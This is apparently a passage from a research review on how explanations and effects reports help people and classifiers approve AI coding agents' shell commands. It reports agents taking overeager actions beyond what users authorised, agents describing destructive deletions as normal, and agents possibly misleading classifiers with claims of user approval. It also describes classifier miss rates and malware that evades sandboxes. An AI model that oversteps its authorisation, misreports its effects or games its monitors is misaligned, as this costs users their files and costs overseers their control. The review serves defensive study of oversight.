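A program judged the outcomes by checking which files survived, and this avoids the problems of comparing wording. The labels also seem sound, because two models given each tool's full code and a full list of its file changes judged all 204 tasks correctly, three times each.

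The developers then varied what the automated approver could see:

| Information given to the automated approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None (every command ran) | 71.6% | n/a |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

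When the automated approver saw only the conversation and the command, it prevented a lot of harm, but it did so by blocking most of the harmless commands too. In another run it saw only the command, and its mistakes depended on how the command looked. It blocked every safe twin that ran `./run.sh` or `./tool`, but only 3 of the 52 that ran `make go`.

The predicted effects are the closest match to a prose explanation, because a model wrote them before the command ran. That model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had more information than most explainers do. It could look at the working directory and read the files the command referred to, and the files those referred to, up to three levels deep. With the predictions, harm fell from 18 tasks to 4, but the automated approver still blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins, the same number as without them.

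Some of this was unavoidable, because the predicting model couldn't read compiled programs. The automated approver blocked all 24 twins that used one. But it also blocked 12 of the 26 twins whose tool was a plain script, which the predicting model could read in full. *Shall We Approve?* attributes this to uncertainty, since a prediction doesn't settle what the command will do. The test didn't measure how many predictions were right, so the predictions may have been wrong, or the automated approver may have blocked twins despite correct predictions.

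With observed effects, it blocked one twin, down from 63, a drop too large to be easily explained by chance. Harm occurred in eight tasks, compared with four when it was given predictions, but each task ran only once, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

The approver in all these runs was a model, so the effect on people is untested. The model blocked commands when it was uncertain, but a person who wants the agent to finish may let an unclear command through. For that person, a vague prediction might prevent little harm and cause few needless refusals.

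### What the report has to contain

In another version of the test, the developers removed the changed lines from the report and left only the names and sizes of changed files. Harm rose from 7.8 to 13.7 percent. All of the increase came from tools that overwrote a file, where harm went from 3 tasks to 10. A deletion is obvious from a list of deleted files, but "modifies `src/app.js`" could describe a bug fix or the loss of the whole program. An explanation for people would also need to distinguish between the two.

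The automated approver did best when it saw only the command and the effects report, without the user's request. One dangerous task ended in harm, and it blocked no twins. This is probably because the harm in these tasks never touches a file that the request names or produces, so any damaged source file shows that the tool is harmful. In real work, a user may ask the agent to delete the `docs` folder, so whoever approves the command needs to know the request to judge whether a report that `docs` is gone describes harm or success.

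The developers also tried a weaker model as the automated approver. With a report of observed effects, its false blocks fell from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but the share of its dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent. An accurate report evidently doesn't help a reader who fails to see that a listed loss is a problem. An inexperienced human approver might have the same trouble.

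Caper's advantage was smaller on tasks not designed around hidden code. *SABER* (2026) is a benchmark of ordinary development requests that can go wrong in many ways, including leaked passwords and weakened security settings. It records what each command changes, because a safe tool and an unsafe one can look equally plausible. In one example, a tool for relocating files makes a limited move, while a tool for reclaiming space deletes an entire shared cache. On 682 of these tasks, the rate of harm was 6.7 percent with Caper, 14.8 percent with Claude Code's automated approver and 19.7 percent with no approval. The agent safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6 percent) than with no approval (57.4 percent).

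Both sets of results come from Caper's developers, who corrected some of the benchmark's scoring rules before using it. Caper also had the lowest rate of harm under the original rules.

### Reading the script or asking for a dry run

An explainer can learn about hidden effects without running anything by reading the code that the command invokes. For `make clean`, it would open the Makefile and find the line that deletes `src` and `.git`. This takes little work and requires only permission to read files. The test of predicted effects evaluated this method, but only with an automated approver. The method reduced harm but not the number of safe twins blocked.

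Reading files also works only if the explainer picks the right one. In a run of the deployment task under Claude Code's automated approver, the agent read a script called `deploy.sh` before running `./tool`, but the tool still overwrote the source file.

Agents don't often check for hidden harm on their own. Zhong and colleagues gave several agents 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. Claude Code investigated and told the user about the problem in one task, after decompiling a program to see what it did. GitHub's Copilot did so in one other task, after reading the packaging scripts. Codex asked for approval in every task, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command, and its prompts showed the command but not the hidden effects.

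Some programs offer a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it. Examples are `git clean -n` and `make -n clean`, which prints the commands in the `clean` recipe. In the workspace where the recipe deletes `src` and `.git`, running `make -n clean` before explaining the command would show the deletion. But if a recipe calls a script, `make -n` prints only the call, not the script's contents. Every Makefile in Caper's dangerous tasks called a script, so a dry run would have shown the script's name but not the harm. `make -n` isn't perfectly safe either, because a recipe can mark lines that run even in a dry run.

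People also do their own dry runs. For *ShellVis*, Horowitz and Heer (2026) interviewed seven programmers about their work in the shell, and three of them put `echo` in front of commands that might destroy something. `echo` prints the rest of the line after the shell has expanded it. If `OLD` is empty, `echo rm -rf $OLD/*` prints a list of the folders at the top of the disk, which makes the mistake easy to see.

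Putting `echo` before a command to preview it doesn't always prevent damage. `echo sort names.txt > names.txt` still destroys the list of names, because the shell carries out the redirection and replaces the list with the words "sort names.txt". In a line joined by `&&`, `echo` stops only the command right after it from running, and the next one still runs.

Nobody seems to have tested whether explanations improve when the explainer can use a dry run. They probably would for commands like `git clean`, whose dry run lists what it would delete.

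### Showing people the changes

Horowitz and Heer built ShellVis, a program that shows programmers what a script does while they write it. It runs the script on a protected view of the disk, where changes go into a separate layer, and displays next to each line which files that line added, removed or modified. In their example, a script meant to sort photos into folders by year instead renames each photo after its year, so a second photo from 2022 overwrites the first. ShellVis shows the overwrite without changing the real photos.

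The seven programmers used ShellVis for four tasks. One task started from faulty code for deleting the folders listed in a text file. The file contained a blank line, which posed a risk much like that of the empty variable in `rm -rf $OLD/*`. All seven gave the file protection the top rating for helpfulness, and several said they felt more confident.

This is the nearest evidence on how people respond to observed effects, but the task was quite different from answering an approval prompt. The participants wrote and repaired scripts, with time to explore, and nobody asked them to allow or refuse an agent's command. Horowitz and Heer didn't compare them with people who lacked the display, so the study can't show whether ShellVis reduced mistakes. All the participants had at least a year of shell experience, and the tasks suited the tool.

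Previews can also give users misplaced confidence. One participant expected to use language models more with ShellVis because mistakes wouldn't do much harm. But the prototype, which runs on macOS, protects only files that a script names relative to the current folder. If the script gives a full path from the top of the disk, previewing it changes the real file, which could cause the loss that the preview was meant to show.

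A Linux program called `try` already does much of this for single commands, without a model. According to Horowitz and Heer, the user types `try` before the command, reads a list of the files it changed and chooses whether to keep the changes. An approver could have the agent's command run through `try`, but they would have to interpret the list themselves.

### Reviewing changes after the command has run

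Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes out of the underlying files until the user accepts them. The agent sees its edits and deletions as if they had taken effect. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent a summary of what changed, and the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. The user reviews the accumulated changes and decides whether to keep them.

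In tests with YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight of the 11 tasks with hidden effects, without any special instruction. When a code formatter deleted two documentation files, for example, the agent restored the earlier state, read the script and concluded that it was "not a legitimate formatter". In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage, but the user could still review the changes.

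Caper's developers repeated the experiment with a different model on their 102 dangerous tasks, and 35.3 percent ended in harm. Of the 66 runs in which the agent undid something, 3 ended in harm, compared with 33 of the other 36. But the developers judged the changes as the agent handed them over, so a careful user could still have rejected them. It is unknown how many users would notice a missing file in a long list of changes. Zhong and colleagues had a script answer every prompt, and neither study included human participants.

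YoloFS also changes what the user has to approve. Suppose a project depends on a malicious package. The agent runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, and code in the package tries to read the user's private login key. A normal prompt would show `cargo build` before the command ran. YoloFS lets the build start, pauses it when the code tries to read the key, and prompts the user to allow or deny read access to `~/.ssh/id_rsa`. A user who recognises the file can decide without an explanation of `cargo build`.

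*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shell that takes requests in plain English. A model would write the commands, and the shell would produce a short summary of every file or folder they added, deleted or modified. The shell would change the real files immediately but keep the old versions, so a user who discovered a problem days later could still undo it. Undoing an old change can cause new problems, for example if it removes a package that a later one depends on.

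NaSh is a design without an evaluation. Its summary would arrive after the files had changed, so it would help someone decide whether to undo a command, not whether to approve it. The same summary could appear on an approval prompt if the commands first ran on a copy of the files.

### The limits of a trial run

Reversing a trial run undoes only the effects that stay on the machine. If a command deletes a customer's account on a server, restoring the local files won't bring the account back. Caper therefore runs commands without network access and records their attempts to connect. In one task, a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies read the `.env` file and then tried to reach three addresses. The report listed the file read and the connection attempts, and nothing left the container.

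Cutting the network can also hide damage. Suppose the cleanup script in `npm install && npm run clean` deletes too much. If the installation needs a download, it fails in the container, and `&&` keeps the cleanup script from running. The report would then describe a failed installation and omit the deletion. Caper does record that a run failed, which should at least warn the reader that the report may be incomplete.

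Caper's developers suggest letting through traffic to trusted sites such as package registries. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) holds each outgoing request until a fixed policy allows or refuses it, with no person involved. Horowitz and Heer suggest pausing the run and showing the request to the user, who could approve it or type in the reply they expect from the server. But the user may not understand the request either, and Gyawali and colleagues point out that a raw web request would need its own explanation.

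A program can also behave differently from one run to the next, depending on the time, a random number or the machine it runs on. A malicious one can check whether it is in a sandbox and, if so, wait. Caper avoids part of this problem by keeping the result of the run it examined. If a prompt instead showed a preview of `rm -r build` and ran the command again after approval, another program could save a file into `build` before the approver answered, and the second run would delete that file even though the preview hadn't shown it.

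An effects report also doesn't show how much a loss matters. Among the accidents Zhong and colleagues collected where the outcome was known, users could easily recover the files in 31 percent, often from Git. Recovery took real effort in 29 percent, and some or all of the data was permanently lost in 40 percent. The line "deleted `notes.txt`" would look the same in all three groups. To tell an approver whether a deletion is destructive, the explainer would also have to check for another copy.

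Finally, a model that describes the reported changes to an approver can still omit one or explain it away. In one YoloFS task, the agent noted that a deployment script had deleted the source folder, but treated this as normal for a deployment. In another, an installer had overwritten `config.json` and `.env`, and the agent judged the new contents "safe and expected for a dependency installation". Even with a complete list of changes, that agent could have written a description that reassured the user about a harmful one.

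Longer reports leave more room for this. When a report grows past about 4 KB, Caper groups files by folder and then replaces names with counts, and a ten-word description would have to drop much more. For deletions, a program could write the most important line without a model. In the `make clean` example, it could print "Deletes the folders src and .git", and the agent could add its purpose underneath. The model then couldn't leave out the deletion, though the approver would still need to know what `.git` is.

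## Does a separate explainer model help?

A separate explainer starts without the agent's conversation. It may also be a different model, and it may have different information. Each of these differences removes different errors.

Suppose an agent creates a folder called `data` in a temporary location and fills it with test files. An hour later it tries to delete the folder, but by then it is working in the user's project, where another folder called `data` holds the only copy of some survey results. It proposes `rm -r data` with the description "Delete the temporary test data".

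A fresh call to the same model, given only the command, would probably produce something like "Deletes the folder data and everything in it", without the false word "temporary", which came from the agent's conversation. But a fresh call doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge, so a model that misunderstands the `-x` in `git clean -fdx` will probably misunderstand it in a new conversation too.

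A different model might get `-x` right. It might also make the same mistake, because developers train their models on many of the same manuals, tutorials and forum answers. Neither model can work out what the folder contains from `rm -r data` alone.

A list of the files in `data` would let either model mention the survey results. But new information helps only if it is relevant to the command's effect. The same list wouldn't help explain `make clean`, whose effect depends on the Makefile.

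### The chance that both explainers miss an effect

Suppose an approver reads two explanations of each destructive command and notices the loss if either one mentions it. The approver is then uninformed only when both explainers miss the loss. If the first misses a share *p*₁ of losses and the second a share *p*₂, the chance that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two explainers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the explainers always miss the same losses. The first term is the chance that both miss a loss if their misses are unrelated. The second term, the covariance, adds the effect of the correlation. It is *r* times the product of the standard deviations of the two explainers' misses, each of which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

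If each explainer misses 10 percent of losses and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 percent of losses (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses have a correlation *r* of 0.5, both will miss 5.5 percent (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The second explainer then removes almost half of the first one's omissions, not the nine in ten that a designer who assumed independence would expect.

*r* can be high even for two unrelated models if both lack the same information. For example, ten of 100 destructive commands might do their damage in a script that neither model can read. If both models explain the other 90 perfectly, they miss the same ten losses, so *r* is 1 and the second explainer adds nothing. Letting either model read the scripts could help, but adding a third model with the same information wouldn't.

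### How often models make the same mistakes

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for explanations of shell commands. On other tasks, different models share many of their mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for who had built them, so better models may share more of the mistakes they still make.

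The 60 percent matters because two explainers that are wrong in the same way will agree with each other, and an approver will take that agreement as confirmation. It isn't a value of *r*, because it leaves out the questions that only one model got wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that agreement among models can be much weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation (*r*) between two models was 0.39. When all nine gave the same answer, it matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. A standard formula for *n* judges, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), shows that the nine models were equivalent to about two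 independent judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) repeated the test with 32 models and also found them equivalent to about two.

Two other studies give a wider range. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, found an average *r* of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three companies' models made forecasts, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. This table shows what each value would mean for two explainers that each miss 10 percent of losses:

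| Where the value comes from | *r* | Losses that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent explainers | 0 | 1.0% |
| *SynthAVE*, different families | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Kohli, mostly different families | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| *SynthAVE*, same family | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, different companies | 0.77 | 7.9% |

None of these values comes from a task much like explaining commands, and the forecasting figure compares the size of errors, not whether a model missed something. The table is good evidence against assuming independence, but it is a poor guide to the right value for command explanations.

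Coding agents also share mistakes when they write programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which people separately wrote programs to the same specification. Agents using models from several companies wrote 48 programs, which the researchers ran on a million test inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with an expected 115 if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs used the same shortcut. Instead of the smallest circle that encloses three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is the same circle only for some triangles. Describing `git clean -fdx` as deleting compiled files is a similar shortcut, because the description is correct in many projects.

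Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounted for over half of all the failures, and a majority vote easily overrules a single bad program. Voting also can't settle a disagreement between two explainers.

### Models reviewing their own work

No published study appears to have compared agent-written descriptions with a separate explainer's account of the same commands. The closest experiment is Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which tested how models review code and documents containing errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them in the original conversation and in fresh ones, and models from OpenAI and Google also reviewed them.

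Reviewing in a fresh conversation made little difference. The F1 score was 28.6 percent, against 27.1 percent in the original conversation, a gap that could easily be chance, and the model found mostly the same errors in both. A second review in the original conversation lowered the score to 21.7 percent, so an approver who asks an agent to double-check its own description may gain nothing.

A GPT-5.4 review caught errors that a fresh Claude review missed. The Claude review caught 56 of the 150 errors, the GPT-5.4 review caught 64, and together they caught 85. Two fresh Claude reviews together caught only 64. The Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was about *r* = 0.31.

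But the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76 errors and the mixed pair caught 82, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored only 24.0 percent, so a product that uses a weak explainer model to save money might do no better than the agent.

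Both leading reviewers were much worse at noticing missing functions than factual errors. GPT-5.4 caught 58 percent of the factual errors but only 21 percent of the missing functions, and Claude in a fresh conversation caught 48 and 19 percent. If the same is true of explanations, a model that reviews the agent's description will catch a larger share of misstatements than of omissions.

A second model also makes its own mistakes. Of 1,995 false alarms from the OpenAI and Google models, 136 appeared to flag a real tool or feature as nonexistent, possibly because it was missing from the reviewing model's training data. An approver might likewise get an explanation that wrongly describes a new command-line option as invalid.

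These results call for some caution because the paper is a single-author preprint, the errors each review caught were identified by a program, and Song couldn't check the Claude reviews against the model's raw output.

There is better evidence that models overrate work containing mistakes they also make. Kim and colleagues had one model grade others using its own answers as the key. It gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same error.

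A reviewer can also be too strict. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed pairs of programs, one correct and one wrong, written by the same model for the same request. Seven accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong programs, and the other three rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. The best of the ten told the two programs apart in only 19 percent of the pairs.

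All this suggests that it is better for a separate explainer to write its own account from the command, without the agent's description, than to grade that description. The explainer can still make the same mistake as the agent, but it doesn't start from that mistake.

### What Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive

Automated approvers provide indirect evidence about separate explainers because they also assess another model's commands. The best documented is Claude Code's auto mode classifier, which doesn't explain commands. When it blocks one, the agent usually receives the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration".

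Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design of an automated approver, a classifier that received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including shell commands. Anthropic withheld the agent's own messages, the output of earlier commands and the descriptions attached to tool calls, such as "Run the test suite", which human approvers read first.

Anthropic withheld the agent's text because an agent could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. Leaving out command output also kept hostile instructions in files and web pages from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the output, the classifier got worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized. When it received only the tool calls, it missed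 the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. An explainer might also do better with the user's request than with the whole conversation, though Anthropic didn't test the descriptions separately.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast check gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. The same model then reasons at more length about anything the fast check flagged. On 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the fast check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, while the full process blocked only 0.4 percent. But on 52 real overeager actions, the full process missed 17 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the fast check alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate of the full process could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

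In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force push (which overwrites history on a shared server), but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't mention a force push. Users know what they meant, so an explainer would only have needed to report the force push. That makes 17 percent a poor estimate of how often a separate explainer would omit an effect.

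Anthropic has since given the classifier more information. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code runs `git status` and passes on whether there is any. This supplies the fact that was missing for `git reset --hard`. The check is less useful for `git clean -fdx`, because `git status` doesn't normally list ignored files such as `.env`.

The classifier also blocks `rm -rf "$OLD"` if the conversation it receives doesn't show what `OLD` contains. The agent can clear the block by proposing the command again with the path written out. That would also help human approvers, who could then read the target in the prompt.

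More context seems to have reduced misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic responded mainly by adding context, such as the state of the Git repository and whether it was public, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. The same update also added rules for handling data, so the context may not explain all of the improvement. Caper's comparison is cleaner because it kept the same approver model, and adding observed effects nearly eliminated needless blocks.

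### Why the published miss rates differ so much

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and found that it missed 81 percent of dangerous actions. This figure and the 17 percent come from very different tests, so they don't contradict each other.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent or the risk was not. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove old test servers without saying which ones count as old. Consent is hard for the classifier to judge even in ordinary sessions, and these requests made it harder. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they probably overrepresent actions that people could recognize as wrong.

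The 81 percent also includes actions that the classifier never received. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project without a check, and such edits made up 36.8 percent of the actions in the test. When a command-line tool wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

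In another Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers each got one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt. The classifier missed 11 percent of the same commands.

| Test | What the classifier judged | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks, after the improvements | 7% |
| Anthropic, with paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
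| Anthropic, real sessions | Overeager actions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions that followed ambiguous requests | 70.3% |

The classifier changed between some of these tests, but the differences in the cases probably matter more. An explainer's omission rate would vary in the same way.

A second check can add very little. In the test with paid testers, the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Careful reviewers can add more. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of code review, the best agent found 64.2 percent of the bugs that were discovered only after people had merged the code, but missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught before merging.

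### When two explanations disagree

Two explanations of the same command will nearly always differ in wording, and often in content, even when both are true. For example, "Clean the build" and "Deletes every file Git isn't tracking, including ignored ones" are both true of `git clean -fdx`. The approver should act on the explanation that mentions the loss, because its omission from the other is not evidence that nothing will be lost.

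If the explanations really contradict each other, the approver shouldn't choose the more confident one. Asking more models and counting votes isn't much use either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority didn't always choose it.

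When explanations disagree, it is better to look up the disputed fact. The approver can usually find out what an option does from the manual, can list the folder to see what is in `data`, and already knows whether the user asked for the deletion. An approver who can't resolve the disagreement can refuse and ask for a narrower command, which usually means the agent has to make one more attempt.

Looking up disagreements is worthwhile only if they usually point to a real problem. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are destructive, and its descriptions omit the loss in two of those 20. With the same 10 percent miss rate and an *r* of 0.5, a separate explainer would catch about one of the two. If it also raised false alarms on 0.4 percent of the harmless commands, the full classifier's rate on real sessions, the approver would get about four false warnings for that one real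 warning. At 8.5 percent, the rate of the fast check alone, there would be about 83 false warnings, and few people would keep checking them.

The model calls in *Shall We Approve?* cost only about two cents per task. The typical approval took 3.2 seconds, a noticeable wait if it happens on every prompt. However, a program could show the command immediately and add the second explanation when it arrives.

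The larger drawback is the demand on the approver's attention, since a second explanation doubles the reading even when it adds nothing. A program could instead show the second explanation only when it mentions a loss that the agent's description leaves out. This requires comparing the two texts, and if another model does that, it can miss the difference too.

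## How do explanations change what approvers decide?

An explanation can change a decision only if the approver reads it, and people approve nearly every request. In its description of how it built auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's approval prompts. It put the figure at 97 percent in August 2026.

Most of what an agent proposes is harmless, so neither figure shows that approvers are careless. If 30 of 1,000 prompts deserve a refusal, an approver who studies every command and refuses exactly those 30 will approve 97 percent. Someone who refuses 30 prompts at random will also approve 97 percent, but will stop only about one of the bad commands on average.

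Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex. One reason is that users reject a larger share of Claude Code's plans (39 percent) than of its commands. This comparison is weak evidence because a plan covers a whole task, so it contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject one just to ask for a change.

Explanations can't influence approval when people aren't asked for it, and many people have chosen not to be asked. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

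### Planting a dangerous command

Showing approvers a dangerous command they ought to refuse is a better test of whether they are paying attention. When Anthropic did this with the 1,053 paid testers mentioned earlier, only 143 (13.6 percent) refused.

The testers had less at stake than most approvers because they worked in an environment built for the study, where the command didn't threaten their own files. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was comparing the testers with a product it was about to make the default. But even if approvers working in their own projects caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6 percent, they would still miss most of them.

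Anthropic doesn't report what description, if any, the testers saw beside the dangerous command. We therefore can't tell whether those who approved it had a bad explanation, such as "Run the test suite" for a deletion, or ignored a good one, such as "Delete all project files".

People do much better when they are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an informal online game with 40,000 plays, in which players judged commands from an agent. They caught about two in three threats. The players and commands differed from Anthropic's, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from attention, but people playing a game about threats expect to find some.

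The players also disagreed about several prompts because the answer depended on facts that weren't on the screen. One command read `.zshrc`, a file of personal shell settings. Approving it exposes any API keys (passwords that programs use) kept in that file, but is much less risky for people who don't keep keys there. An explanation of the command alone can't show whether the approver does.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

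In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or outside services.

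Among the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. That gap is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often approved destructive or privileged commands without scrutiny than those who didn't. The same was true of three other types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. If so, approvers may also look more closely at an effects report, since a shell command has no diff until it runs.

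That reading needs some caution because people who inspect diffs may simply be more careful, although developers who reviewed code carefully in general weren't more careful about actions. Wu and colleagues also tested 76 combinations of habits and actions, and only six of the links remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. One of the six ran in the opposite direction, with developers who consulted documentation more likely to let an agent read sensitive files without close review. That link probably doesn't mean that reading documentation makes people careless.

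Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review more closely either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who weren't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more commands.

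Developers reported all of this about themselves, and some may have misremembered or made themselves look better. A quick approval can also be sensible, since somebody who has run `npm test` a hundred times in the same project doesn't need to study it again. The survey didn't ask what explanations the developers saw, so it describes habits that could limit an explanation's effect rather than the effect itself.

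Interviews with software practitioners suggest one way an explanation could break those habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. A few words on a prompt can change how risky a command feels, even if they are false.

### Experiments with approval prompts

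No published experiment appears to have varied the explanation beside an agent's shell commands and measured what approvers decided. The closest experiment is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which concerns email, shared documents and purchasing.

In one of its scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can't spot the problem from the request alone. This is similar to `make clean`, where the harm is in a recipe that the approver can't see.

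Eighty volunteers judged such requests. Each used one of four approval prompts and made 12 decisions, half of them about proposals that broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
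| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The short description is the closest to an agent-written description, and people who saw only that approved more than half of the unsafe proposals. With the consequence statement, they approved about a quarter. Some of the improvement may have come from general caution, because approvals of legitimate proposals also fell. But they fell by only 6 percentage points, compared with 31 for unsafe proposals, so people were mostly getting better at telling the two apart.

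Most of the gain came from showing people more facts. The log and the consequence statement contained the same information, and the difference between them was small and uncertain. After adjustment, the consequence statement did 7.9 points better, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. It also seemed to save about five seconds on a typical decision.

A single statement didn't help in the most complex cases, where the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals whether they had the log or the statement. A command that starts a script that starts another script may be just as hard to summarize in one line.

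The volunteers also worked under different conditions from approvers. Half of what they saw was unsafe, so they had good reason to stay alert, and the consequence statements were always right. The developers of the prompt warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the overreliance it was meant to prevent. They call for a study that deliberately gives people wrong or incomplete summaries, which would be the most useful experiment for approvers of shell commands.

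#### An accurate description can still fail

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved, and didn't recommend an answer.

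One group, which decided on all 18 actions, approved the seven unrequested ones 40 percent of the time. Twelve of 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. The description mentioned the deletion, so an omission can't explain their approval.

A different group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as deleting things. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they saw, including the deletion of the timesheet in 17 of 29 cases. The wording of the prompts was identical, so something else about the design must have affected their decisions. Part of the difference is selection, because people who chose "never" for a category didn't get those prompts.

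Some of these approvals weren't mistakes, because an action can go beyond the request and still be welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people in the first group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport and confirm a flight. The day was also a simulation, so no one's real timesheet was at risk. Still, Yan's results suggest that a prompt should remind approvers what they asked for. An approver who reads "Deletes the folder data and everything in it" still has to compare that with a request they may have typed an hour ago.

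People in the study felt about equally in control under every design, including the one that let the most unrequested actions through. Approvers' reported sense of control is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation protects them.

### When people check and when they trust

Researchers have run many more experiments on how explanations affect people who get advice from an AI. The usual worry is *overreliance*, or accepting wrong advice. The results look contradictory at first.

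Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, had people judge whether reviews were positive or negative and answer questions from a law school entrance test. An AI about as accurate as the participants gave them advice, with or without an explanation. The advice helped, but adding explanations didn't help further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

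In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before relying on an AI. Their 199 participants had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, while others had to ask for the advice, wait for it or make their own choice first. These delays and extra steps reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but participants least liked the designs that reduced it most.
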